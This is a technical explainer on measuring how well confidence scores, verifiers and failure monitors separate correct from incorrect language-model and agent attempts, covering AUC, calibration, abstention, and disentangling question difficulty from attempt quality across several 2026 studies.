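Scores that crowd near 0 or 1 are easier to tell apart when plotted as log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which turns 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.9999 into 9.2. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), between 68% and 96% of a judge model's probabilities of "yes" were near 0 or 1, depending on the model and benchmark. Most scores still differed slightly, since the largest group of exactly equal values had between 17 and 173 items. The AUC uses those differences, but a histogram of the probabilities hides them in two spikes, as if the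 judge gave only yes-or-no verdicts.

A spike at one value can also be an artefact. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), which covers the stated confidence of 33 frontier models, corrected an earlier version that treated values supplied by the parsing software as the models' own.

### The gap between the means

If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions, we can calculate the AUC from the means and standard deviations. Let $X$ be the score of a random correct attempt, with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$, and $Y$ the score of a random incorrect attempt, with $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$. The difference $X - Y$ is also normal. Its mean is $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, and its variance is $\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2$ because the two draws are independent. The AUC is the probability that this difference is positive:

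$$\text{AUC} = P(X - Y > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}}\right).$$

When both standard deviations equal $\sigma$, the denominator is $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. Writing $d'$ for the gap in standard deviations then gives the earlier formula, $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$.

| Gap $d'$ | AUC | Area shared by the two curves | Incorrect attempts that outscore the median correct one |
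|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 92% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 80% | 31% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 62% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 13% | 0.1% |

The gap $d'$ is an effect size, which doesn't depend on the number of attempts. But with enough attempts, the difference in means becomes highly statistically significant even when the curves share 92% of their area.

The spread of each group also matters. In the following three cases, the means are 1 apart and the AUC is 0.76.

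| Standard deviation, correct | Standard deviation, incorrect | Correct attempts accepted if we accept 5% of incorrect ones | Incorrect attempts rejected if we reject 5% of correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1% | 55% |
| 1.32 | 0.5 | 55% | 1% |

When the scores of incorrect attempts are more spread out than those of correct attempts, incorrect attempts fill both ends of the scale, so a very low or very high score almost always means an error. When the scores of correct attempts are more spread out, a high score is strong evidence of a correct answer, but a low score is weak evidence either way.

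*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect size instead of the AUC for this reason. It divides the gap in means by $\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2)/2}$ and argues that the result reflects how cleanly a cutoff at the most confident 10% of traces works. But all three cases in the table have an effect size of exactly 1 by this formula. A percentage cutoff depends only on the order of the scores, so how well it works depends on how many incorrect attempts are in the upper tail. A plot of the score distributions shows this, but neither the AUC nor the effect size measures it.

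### Five measured cases

*UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 105,840 answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. The answers came from running 210 questions three times under each of 168 configurations, which combined Qwen3 models of different sizes with different amounts of search. Each answer's score was the mean of its step scores.

Correct answers had a mean score of 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.18, and most scored close to 1. Incorrect answers had a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.29, and their distribution was much flatter. The AUC was 0.807, so on average a correct answer scored below about 19% of the incorrect ones. The AUC formula for normal distributions gives 0.80 from the same means and standard deviations, although neither group is close to normal.

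Huang and colleagues conclude that the verifier gives incorrect answers scattered scores rather than systematically high ones. However, most of their configurations generate several candidates and return the one with the highest score. Many of the incorrect answers in the plot were therefore selected for their high scores, and the distributions for unselected attempts could look different. The sample also mixes weak and strong models, which may account for part of the separation between correct and incorrect answers.

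In *DualSpec*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) scored the steps of research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and visiting pages. To save time, a small model drafts each step, and a large model checks whether the agent is making progress, answering "Yes" or "No". The score is the large model's log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". For each complete run, they calculated the mean and the 25th percentile of the step scores. The 25th percentile gives more weight to low-scoring steps.

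In Zhong and colleagues' plots, runs with a correct final answer scored higher on both measures, on two benchmarks and with two pairs of models. They report no AUC, and the samples may be small. One benchmark has 103 questions, of which the full-size Qwen agent solved 29%. With 30 correct and 73 incorrect runs, an AUC of 0.75 would have a standard error of almost 0.06. The plots are good evidence that the scores are related to whether the final answer is correct, but not of how well the scores rank runs.

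The same score can separate the groups on one benchmark and not on another. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, designed a method called TRACE that stops a model's reasoning once its answer is stable. TRACE asks for a trial answer after each step and looks at the last five. In the default setting, the stability score is

$$S = 0.7 \times \text{share of the five trial answers that agree} + 0.3 \times \text{mean confidence in that answer}.$$

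The model stops when the score reaches 0.8. If all five trial answers agree, a mean confidence of one third is enough. If four agree, the mean confidence must be at least 0.8. If only three agree, the score can't reach the threshold at any confidence.

On MATH and AMC23, a set of high-school competition problems, incorrect answers rarely had very high stability scores. On the AIME and OlympiadBench, which are harder, the curves for correct and incorrect answers partly overlapped because the model sometimes settled on a wrong answer. The density curves understate this problem because they don't show how many answers are in each group. When Qwen3-8B reasoned to the end, it was right on 95% of the MATH problems but only 60% of the 2025 AIME problems. Even if the same share of incorrect answers passed the threshold on both, incorrect answers above the threshold would be about eight times as common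 on the AIME.

Incorrect attempts can score higher on average than correct ones. Pathak and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from nine models on six benchmarks. Their confidence score is the average probability of the least likely 10% of tokens in a trace. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GSM8K, the score distributions for correct and incorrect traces were well separated. For Llama 3.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they nearly coincided. Incorrect traces had higher average confidence in 24 of the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, including Qwen2.5-Math on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems.

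The direction of these differences is more credible than their size. One table lists effect sizes up to 18.5, which would mean that the groups do not overlap, while another part of the paper gives an average magnitude of 1.5. Reversing the score would not solve the problem, because the difference for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH was in the usual direction.

Repetition can make confidence misleading. Phi-4-Reasoning sometimes solved a problem and then repeated phrases such as "I'll produce answer" for thousands of characters. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it raises the confidence score without improving the reasoning. It is unclear whether this also explains the result for Qwen2.5-Math.

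In the fifth case, the scores hardly vary. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the stated values were 95 or higher. Two models never gave a value below 50. The AUCs still ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and Cacioli attributes them to the 3% to 13% of answers with lower confidence.

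When few answers have confidence below 95, they can raise the AUC only by a limited amount. Suppose a model gets 650 of 1,000 answers right, and 130 answers have confidence below 95. In the best case, all 130 are wrong, so 37% of the 350 wrong answers rank below every right answer. If all the other answers tie, the AUC is $(1 + 0.37)/2 = 0.69$. Differences between scores from 95 to 100 could raise it further, but for most answers the model gives almost the same score whether it is right or wrong.

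This result comes from small models and one short prompt. Asking for one of ten verbal categories instead of a number gave worse results, because most of the models then stopped answering the questions properly. Stated confidence seems more useful in models that reason before answering. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence had a higher AUC than a measure based on token probabilities in four of seven tests with reasoning models.

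### From the distributions to a decision

Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of correct attempts and 20% of incorrect ones. For two normal curves of equal spread, that requires a gap of 1.68 standard deviations, or an AUC of 0.88. Precision also depends on the share $p$ of all attempts that are correct. Bayes' rule gives the earlier formula for precision in a different form:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{\text{TPR} \cdot p}{\text{TPR} \cdot p + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-p)}.$$

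Precision is the share of all attempts that are both correct and accepted, divided by the share that are accepted. If half of all attempts are correct, precision is $0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80\%$. If a tenth are correct, it is $0.08/(0.08 + 0.18) = 31\%$. In the second case, 1,000 attempts include 100 correct ones, of which 80 are accepted, and 900 incorrect ones, of which 180 are accepted.

| Attempts that are correct | Accepted | Correct among the accepted | Correct among the rejected |
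|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 97% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 10% | 26% | 31% | 3% |
| 1% | 21% | 4% | 0.3% |

Passing the threshold multiplies an attempt's odds of being correct by TPR/FPR, which is 4 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or 31%. A precision of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so reaching it from the same starting odds requires a TPR/FPR of 81. To still accept 80% of correct attempts, we can accept only about 1% of incorrect ones. If the scores of correct and incorrect attempts are normally distributed with equal spread, that takes an AUC of about 0.99.

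For an individual score, the multiplier is the ratio of the heights of the two density curves at that score. In the histogram example, the correct bar was half as tall as the incorrect one when we plotted shares. This halves the starting odds of 900 to 100, from 9 to 4.5, which again gives an 82% chance that the answer is correct. To know how far to trust a score, we need the group sizes as well as the density curves.

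On harder questions, fewer attempts are correct and the distributions may overlap more, as they did for TRACE on the AIME, so a threshold that gave 90% precision on easy questions may give much lower precision on hard ones. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science, where a single threshold would work less well.

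### Abstention

The same calculation applies to abstention. Researchers call the share of questions answered the coverage, and the error rate among the answers is one minus the precision. In the first row of the table above, abstaining reduces the error rate from 10% to under 3% at a coverage of 74%. The cost is that 69% of the withheld answers would have been right. (A system can also try again after a rejection instead of abstaining.)

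The idea is much older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for trading errors against the cost of rejecting a case. In the simplest version, a right answer gains $b$, a wrong one costs $c$, and abstaining is worth nothing. If $q$ is the probability that the answer is right, answering is better when

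$$q\,b > (1-q)\,c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a right one, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

The same threshold can give very different results for models with similar AUCs. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) evaluates models that give a probability for each option. Here are the results for four of them when they answer only if an option's probability is at least 0.90.

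| Model | AUC | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.901 | 69% | 1.7% |
| Clef | 0.865 | 65% | 3.4% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 82% | 7.4% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 16% | 3.0% |

Clef and Mercury Decide have the same AUC, but Mercury Decide makes more than twice as many errors per answer. It also answers more questions, so part of the difference comes from where the 0.90 threshold falls in each model's score distribution. Kev 4B has a much lower AUC than Mercury Decide and fewer than half as many errors per answer, but it answers only about one question in six. A fair comparison would set a separate threshold for each model so that all have the same coverage, or would use their risk-coverage curves.

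A developer often starts with an acceptable error rate and uses labelled examples to find the threshold that achieves it. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures how well this works on new questions. If the target is 5% and the actual error rate is 8%, the threshold misses by three percentage points. The target calibration error is the average of these misses over a range of targets. For abstention, it is more informative than the AUC, because a threshold can miss its target even when the ranking is good.

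A stricter threshold also takes more computation if the model keeps working until it passes. With TRACE, raising the stopping threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78.1% to 81.3% and the average length of its reasoning from 2,800 to 3,600 tokens.

### Calibration and ranking

A threshold based on how bad each kind of error is only works if a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. A threshold found with labelled examples doesn't need this, because it depends only on which attempts score higher. As the earlier example of Models A and B showed, a score can be well calibrated but rank poorly, or the reverse. Poor ranking is much harder to fix than poor calibration. Here are two invented scores, each tested on 500 correct and 500 incorrect attempts.

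| | Value given | Correct attempts | Incorrect attempts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score C | 0.6 | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| | 0.4 | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Score D | 0.3 | 500 | 0 | 100% |
| | 0.2 | 0 | 500 | 0% |

Score C is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of attempts scored 0.6 and 40% of those scored 0.4 are correct. But its AUC is only 0.60, and at any threshold, at most 60% of the accepted attempts are correct. Score D has an AUC of 1, but its values are badly wrong as probabilities.

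With a few labelled examples, we could make score D perfectly calibrated by replacing 0.3 with 1 and 0.2 with 0. Score C can't be improved this way, because changing its two values doesn't separate the wrong attempts that scored 0.6 from the right ones. For the same reason, Cacioli argues that rescaling can't fix stated confidence that is almost always at the top of the scale.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups $N$ attempts into bins by score and averages the difference between the mean score and the share correct in each bin:

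$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{share correct}_b - \text{mean score}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of attempts in bin $b$. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports both measures for a DeepSeek model on 99 trivia questions. The model's P(True) had an AUC of 0.920 and an ECE of 0.133. The model was right 91% of the time, but P(True) averaged only 0.78. Another score in the same test had a better ECE of 0.064 and a much worse AUC of 0.765. Only about nine answers were wrong, so neither AUC is precise.

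Recent agents can also rank their answers well while being too cautious. In *EarthRecord* (2026), agents answered questions about land changes in satellite images and reported their confidence.

| Model | AUC | Runs with confidence of 0.9 or more | Accuracy of those runs | Runs with confidence below 0.7 | Accuracy of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.85 | 36.5% | 99.5% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
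| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.84 | 4.8% | 100% | 44.3% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.79 | 1.9% | 100% | 37.4% | 79.0% |

GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have almost the same AUC. But a developer who accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 would keep more than a third of GPT-6.1 Terra's answers and fewer than one in twenty of Claude Sonnet 5.5's. The same threshold would make Claude Opus 5.5 nearly useless, even though about four in five of its answers with a confidence below 0.7 were correct.

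Raising all of an agent's confidence values by the same amount would not fully correct its underconfidence. On questions that required only calculations from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average confidence of 0.71 and was right 94% of the time. On questions that required a map, the figures were 0.63 and 79%. Adding 0.23 would make its average confidence match its accuracy on the calculation questions, but would leave it about seven points too high on the map questions.

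## Does the score judge the attempt or only the difficulty of the question?

A score can have a high AUC because it separates easy questions from hard ones, even if it doesn't separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions and ten attempts at each. Nine attempts at the easy question and one at the hard question are correct. The score is 1 for every attempt at the easy question and 0 for every attempt at the hard one. Pairing each of the ten correct attempts with each of the ten incorrect ones gives 100 pairs.

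| Correct attempt from | Incorrect attempt from | Pairs | Higher score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Hard question | Hard question | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tie | 4.5 |
| Easy question | Hard question | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct attempt | 81 |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 × 1 = 1 | Incorrect attempt | 0 |

The points add up to 90, so the pooled AUC is 0.9. Within each question, every pair ties, so the AUC is 0.5. A developer who used this score to pick one of ten answers to the same question would be picking at random.

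*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same numbers in recorded runs of a coding agent. The agent solved one programming task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. If we score each run by how often the agent solved its task, the AUC is 0.9 over all 20 runs and 0.5 within each task.

### Splitting the pooled AUC

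The AUC is an average over pairs, so we can average the same-question pairs and the different-question pairs separately and then combine the two. If question $q$ has $P_q$ correct and $N_q$ incorrect attempts, it contributes $P_q N_q$ same-question pairs. The share of all pairs that come from the same question is

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_q P_q N_q}{\left(\sum_q P_q\right)\left(\sum_q N_q\right)},$$

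and the pooled AUC is

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{different}}.$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.18, the same-question AUC is 0.5 and the different-question AUC is 81/82, or 0.988. The weighted average is again 0.9.

$\lambda$ becomes very small as the number of questions grows. If $Q$ questions are equally hard and have the same number of attempts, a correct attempt shares its question with one in $Q$ of the incorrect attempts, so $\lambda = 1/Q$. If the questions differ in difficulty, $\lambda$ is even smaller, because easy questions have few incorrect attempts and hard ones have few correct attempts. Sampling more attempts per question doesn't raise $\lambda$, since the number of different-question pairs grows as fast as the number of same-question pairs. With 200 questions, at most 0.5% of pairs come from the same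 question. If a score went from random to perfect on those pairs and stayed the same on all others, the pooled AUC would rise by at most 0.0025.

Many studies sample only one attempt per question. Then either $P_q$ or $N_q$ is zero for every question, so there are no same-question pairs and $\lambda$ is zero. We can't use such data to measure how well the score would separate two attempts at the same question.

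Difficulty alone can produce a high different-question AUC. Suppose the model's chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across a large set of questions. A score equal to that chance would have a pooled AUC of 0.83, even though it would be the same for every attempt at a given question. A score that responds to errors in the reasoning would also rank most different-question pairs correctly, so a high different-question AUC doesn't mean that the score reflects only difficulty.

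### How far difficulty alone can go

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) tested how well a problem's difficulty alone predicts whether a solution is correct, using 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to 91,573 maths problems. Each solution's score was the share of the other solutions to the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so the score recorded whether that one was right. This measure of difficulty had an AUC of 0.873, while published AUCs for probes of internal activations are between 0.79 and 0.95. On 64 questions from GPQA, with 256 attempts at each by Llama 3.3 70B, the same measure had an AUC of 0.917.

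This score requires graded attempts at the same question, so it isn't meant for practical use. It always ranks incorrect attempts above correct ones at the same question, which makes the within-question AUC 0. For example, if three of ten attempts are correct, each correct attempt has two correct ones among the other nine, while each incorrect attempt has three. The pooled AUC is still high because so few pairs come from the same question.

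Bulut also tested whether a published result would hold in a within-question comparison. In 2025, Joey David reported an AUC of 0.84 for a probe that predicts from the first four tokens of reasoning whether the final answer will be correct. David had one attempt per problem. Bulut closely reproduced the set-up with public data containing 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 at each of 128 MATH problems. Bulut calculated the pooled AUC from eight attempts per problem, and the within-question AUC from all 256 attempts at each of the 22 problems where the model was neither almost always right nor almost always wrong.

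| Tokens generated | Pooled AUC | Within-question AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 |

At four tokens, the 95% interval for the within-question AUC runs from 0.466 to 0.527, so on average the probe can be only slightly better or worse than chance at telling correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. The pooled AUC also falls quickly. Bulut's explanation is that the activations at the first few tokens still contain information about the problem, and that this information fades as the model writes.

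Training on all the problems together might have caused the probe to miss a real signal, so Bulut subtracted each problem's average activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Its within-question AUC was 0.49 at four tokens, 0.556 at 32, and between 0.52 and 0.54 after that. Bulut also trained a separate probe for each of the 22 problems. At four tokens, three of these probes had AUCs from 0.78 to 0.92. On two of the three problems, failed attempts were only a sixth to a quarter as long as successful ones, because the model sometimes answered without reasoning. On the third, the lengths were similar, so the attempts seem to have differed in content from the start. But these three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures, and the probes detected no signal on the problems with the most failures.

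In a separate experiment, Bulut tested whether signals from the start of a trace improve on predictions made from the question. He fixed the analysis in advance and used two small models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B, on 89 MATH problems. The baseline predicted success from the problem's difficulty level, its topic, simple features of its text and the identity of the model. The full version added 15 summary measures of the first 512 tokens, including entropy and changes in the activations. On held-out problems, the AUC was 0.83 for the baseline and 0.85 for the full version.

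The 95% interval for this gain of 0.026 runs from −0.054 to 0.167. The test set had only 33 attempts at 17 problems, so a substantial gain is still possible. The 22-problem analysis is much stronger evidence, but it covers one model and one subject. It also uses only the first 512 tokens of each trace, and a score that uses the complete trace could do better.

Scores based on continuations can also be misleading when the continuations have a token limit. A partial solution's score often depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. If each continuation may use only 1,024 tokens of reasoning, the score can rise suddenly because the remaining work finally fits within the limit, even without a breakthrough in the reasoning. Bulut compared continuations with fresh attempts that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of 178 combinations of problem and model showed a large advantage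 for the partial solution that a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens didn't remove. In nine cases where the token budgets matched exactly, continuing always beat starting again, but in most cases a longer fresh attempt did just as well.

### Token certainty within and between questions

Zhou and colleagues scored complete traces from five reasoning models in the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families. The questions came from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and from GPQA. They used three standard measures of token certainty and a fourth measure, the logit gap, which is the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. They averaged each measure over the whole trace.

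They then calculated a within-question AUC, which compares correct and incorrect attempts at the same question and weights every question equally. They also calculated a cross-question index, which is the probability that, when the model answers two questions with different accuracy, the one with higher accuracy also has higher average certainty.

| Certainty measure | Within-question AUC | Cross-question index |
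|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log-probability of the likeliest token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

The cross-question index was higher in all 60 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, although the difference was clearly above zero in only 34. The within-question AUC varied a lot between models. With the logit gap, it was 0.674 for Qwen3-8B but only 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B.

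The table exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The cross-question index averages certainty over many attempts, which removes noise, while the within-question AUC compares single attempts. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared single attempts in both cases. For the logit gap, the AUC was 0.583 for same-question pairs and 0.801 for different-question pairs. On average, 99.05% of pairs came from different questions, so the pooled AUC was 0.799 and almost entirely hid the weaker result. (The same-question figure is lower than the 0.615 in the table because it weights questions by their number of pairs.)

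The cross-question index also includes questions that a model always or never answers correctly, which the within-question AUC cannot include. When Zhou and colleagues removed these questions, the index for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the within-question AUC was no longer statistically clear. Much of that lead therefore comes from separating the easiest and hardest questions from the rest.

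Information about a question's difficulty and information about whether an attempt is correct also appear in different parts of a trace. Certainty over the first 1,000 tokens ranks questions about as well as certainty over longer stretches, but it is nearly useless for comparing attempts at the same question. Certainty near the end works better for that, though even certainty over the final answer's tokens had an average within-question AUC of only 0.633.

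Zhou and colleagues used this to design a voting method that uses less compute. For each question, the model keeps sampling until 32 attempts have high certainty over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has made 256 attempts. Hard questions usually get more attempts. The method then ranks the attempts by their certainty over the last 500 tokens and gives higher-ranked attempts more weight in the vote.

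| Number of attempts | Vote | Accuracy | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 | Majority | 78.71% | 100% |
| Always 256 | Weighted by late certainty | 79.71% | 100% |
| Set by early certainty | Majority | 78.44% | 17.6% |
| Set by early certainty | Weighted by late certainty | 79.54% | 17.6% |

Early certainty carries information about the question, and using it to make a decision about the question cut the cost by more than 80% with almost no loss of accuracy. Late certainty carries weaker information about the attempt. Using it to choose an answer raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, and didn't help every model.

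### Agents

With agents, researchers often score every step rather than the whole run, and each step inherits the run's final outcome. A step can then get a high score because the task is easy, because the run is going well, or because of its position in the run. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separates these with four AUCs:

- The pooled AUC compares any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run.
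- The between-task AUC does the same after replacing each step's score with the average for its task.
- The within-task AUC compares only steps from runs at the same task.
- The depth-matched AUC compares only steps with the same number in runs at the same task.

The agent was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At each step, it stated its confidence that the run would succeed. Hathidara trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded confidence close to the run's outcome, and tested several versions of the reward. These results are for the version with the largest pooled gain.

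| AUC | Steps | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.790 |
| Between-task | First three | 0.825 | 0.897 |
| Within-task | First three | 0.606 | 0.661 |
| Depth-matched | All | 0.633 | 0.667 |

The pooled and between-task gains are statistically clear, but the other two are not. The within-task figures before and after training come from partly different tasks, because a task counts only if the agent both succeeded and failed at it. On the seven tasks that counted both times, the within-task AUC changed by −0.092 (95% interval −0.262 to 0.062). Training made the agent better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but there is no good evidence that it got better at predicting which runs of the same task would fail.

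The text game TextWorld was a partial exception. Training there raised the within-task AUC over the first three steps by 0.070 (interval 0.010 to 0.130). But an agent trained only to state its confidence in the right format had a similar AUC, so the gain may not come from the reward for accurate confidence.

A step's position can predict whether a run succeeds better than the agent's confidence does. Over all steps in ALFWorld, the untrained agent's confidence had a pooled AUC of 0.740, while a score that only ranked earlier steps higher had an AUC of 0.817. Failed runs usually continue until the agent runs out of steps, so late steps come mostly from failures. Over the first three steps, the position score's AUC falls to 0.5, which is chance.

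Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reached similar conclusions with far more data, mostly from coding agents. More than 99.93% of the pairs in the collections they examined compared different tasks or different models. They trained a predictor on features such as error messages, repeated actions and message length, using only the turns completed so far. These are the results for about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models.

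| Turns completed | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| None (score based on the task's failure rate) | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The within-task AUC rises as the run progresses. It also rose among runs that lasted at least ten turns, from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the increase isn't just because short runs drop out. With the much stronger Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second to the twentieth turn, while the pooled AUC was about 0.66.

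Stronger models' failures seem to be harder to predict. Across 17 models on a third benchmark, within-task AUC had a correlation of −0.66 with capability, and it was 0.832 for the weakest model but below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models also differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. Still, a monitor that works for a weak agent could fail for a strong one.

Other monitors had the same weakness early in a run. EarlyEval, a published system for predicting failure, had a pooled AUC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. All runs of a task look the same at that point, so the within-task AUC was exactly 0.5. After one step, it was between 0.49 and 0.52. Probes of the agent's internal activations over the first ten turns averaged about 0.51, even though the activations contained plenty of information about the software project and the length of the run so far.

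### Evidence that scores do reflect the attempt

Some scores do separate attempts at the same question. For example, Lightman and colleagues selected solutions more accurately with their PRM than by majority vote, which would be impossible with a score that depended only on difficulty. Their PRM checks complete solutions, whereas Bulut's probe used only the beginning of a trace.

*Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports good results with difficulty held constant. Its method, XCONF, keeps a record of a model's past attempts and their outcomes. After a new attempt, it finds the 50 past attempts at the most similar tasks where the model stated a similar confidence, and counts how many succeeded. It then shows the model this record, asks for a new confidence and averages the two numbers.

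Because XCONF looks up similar tasks, it could easily end up measuring only how difficult a question is. To test this, the researchers compared attempts only at questions of equal difficulty, measured by how often three other models answered them correctly. XCONF still had an average AUC of 0.79 and was above chance in 35 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The AUC of the model's ordinary stated confidence was about 0.05 lower, so stated confidence also contained information beyond this measure of difficulty.

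But results from three other models measure difficulty only roughly. Suppose again that the chance of success varies evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, that all four models have the same chance on each question, and that each tries it once. If we compare only questions that the same number of the other three models got right, a score equal to the exact chance of success still has an AUC of about 0.75. A question can also be hard for one model and easy for the others, which the control doesn't account for. So we can't infer from the 0.79 how well XCONF would separate correct from incorrect attempts at the same question.

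Another of their comparisons gives better evidence. On three agent benchmarks, they ran XCONF before the attempt, using only the task, and again with the completed run.

| Benchmark | AUC from the task alone | AUC after the run |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| AppWorld | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.67 | 0.80 |

These are averages over four models, and the AUC rose for every model on every benchmark. Completed runs therefore contain useful information that this method didn't get from the task alone. Some of that information may still be about difficulty, since we can also learn that a task is hard by watching an agent struggle with it.

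*Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (Ghinassi, Nguyen Gia La and Ong, 2026) found that a similar control removed most of the effect. The models answered questions about images and sound six times each. The researchers converted the reasoning steps and the images or sound into vectors, scored the reasoning by how close the vectors were to each other, and used these scores to weight the votes for each answer. On image questions with a Gemini model, one such score had an AUC of 0.732, which fell to 0.575 when they compared only questions where the same share of the six answers agreed.

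Agreement between answers tends to be lower on hard questions, though it is not the same as difficulty. Because the weighted score already included agreement, much of the drop was to be expected. The remaining 0.575 was statistically clear, but in many other combinations of model and question type, nothing detectable remained.

### When a difficulty signal is enough

For many decisions, it doesn't matter whether a low score comes from a hard question or a bad attempt. In either case, a developer may want to send the question to a stronger model, sample more answers, or have a person check it. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the 10% of attempts with the lowest XCONF confidence, the success rate of the rest rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points. That gain is useful even if the score only identified hard questions.

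The pooled AUC is the right measure for such decisions, but a predictor that uses only the question might work just as well with less compute. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite one for SWE-bench Verified with an AUC of 0.841. On the benchmark with 17 models, they compared the task's past failure rate and the current run as predictors. The failure rate alone had a pooled AUC of 0.894, and the complete run alone had 0.726. Combining them gave 0.923, so the run added only 0.029 to the failure rate's AUC.

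A difficulty signal can't help choose among answers to one question or decide which of several runs to stop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested what this means in practice by replaying recorded runs with a fixed number of tokens. One strategy chose which task to try next, based on the success rates of another model and the average cost of each task. With 2 million tokens, it solved 162 tasks with a Qwen model, compared with 53 when the agent simply took the tasks in turn. Perfect knowledge of the Qwen model's success rates would have solved 173. (The average costs came from the full set of recorded runs, so a developer starting from scratch would do less well.)

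Stopping runs that looked likely to fail was much less effective than choosing tasks by expected success. With a second model, it solved between 17 and 49 fewer tasks, depending on the budget. It did no better than taking the tasks in turn. Combining the two strategies was no better than using expected success alone to choose tasks.

The researchers then simulated better monitors to find out when stopping runs early would help. For early stopping to help, the within-task AUC had to be about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.93 with 5 million. The real monitors were far below this early in a run, with values between 0.50 and 0.55. On another collection of runs, even a perfect monitor brought no benefit until the budget reached 25 million tokens. These thresholds depend on the tasks and costs.

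### Three ways to check

Researchers can control for difficulty with a question-only baseline, with several attempts per question, or by comparing questions of similar difficulty.

| Method | Attempts needed per question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add the score to a question-only baseline | One | A weak baseline makes the score look better than it is |
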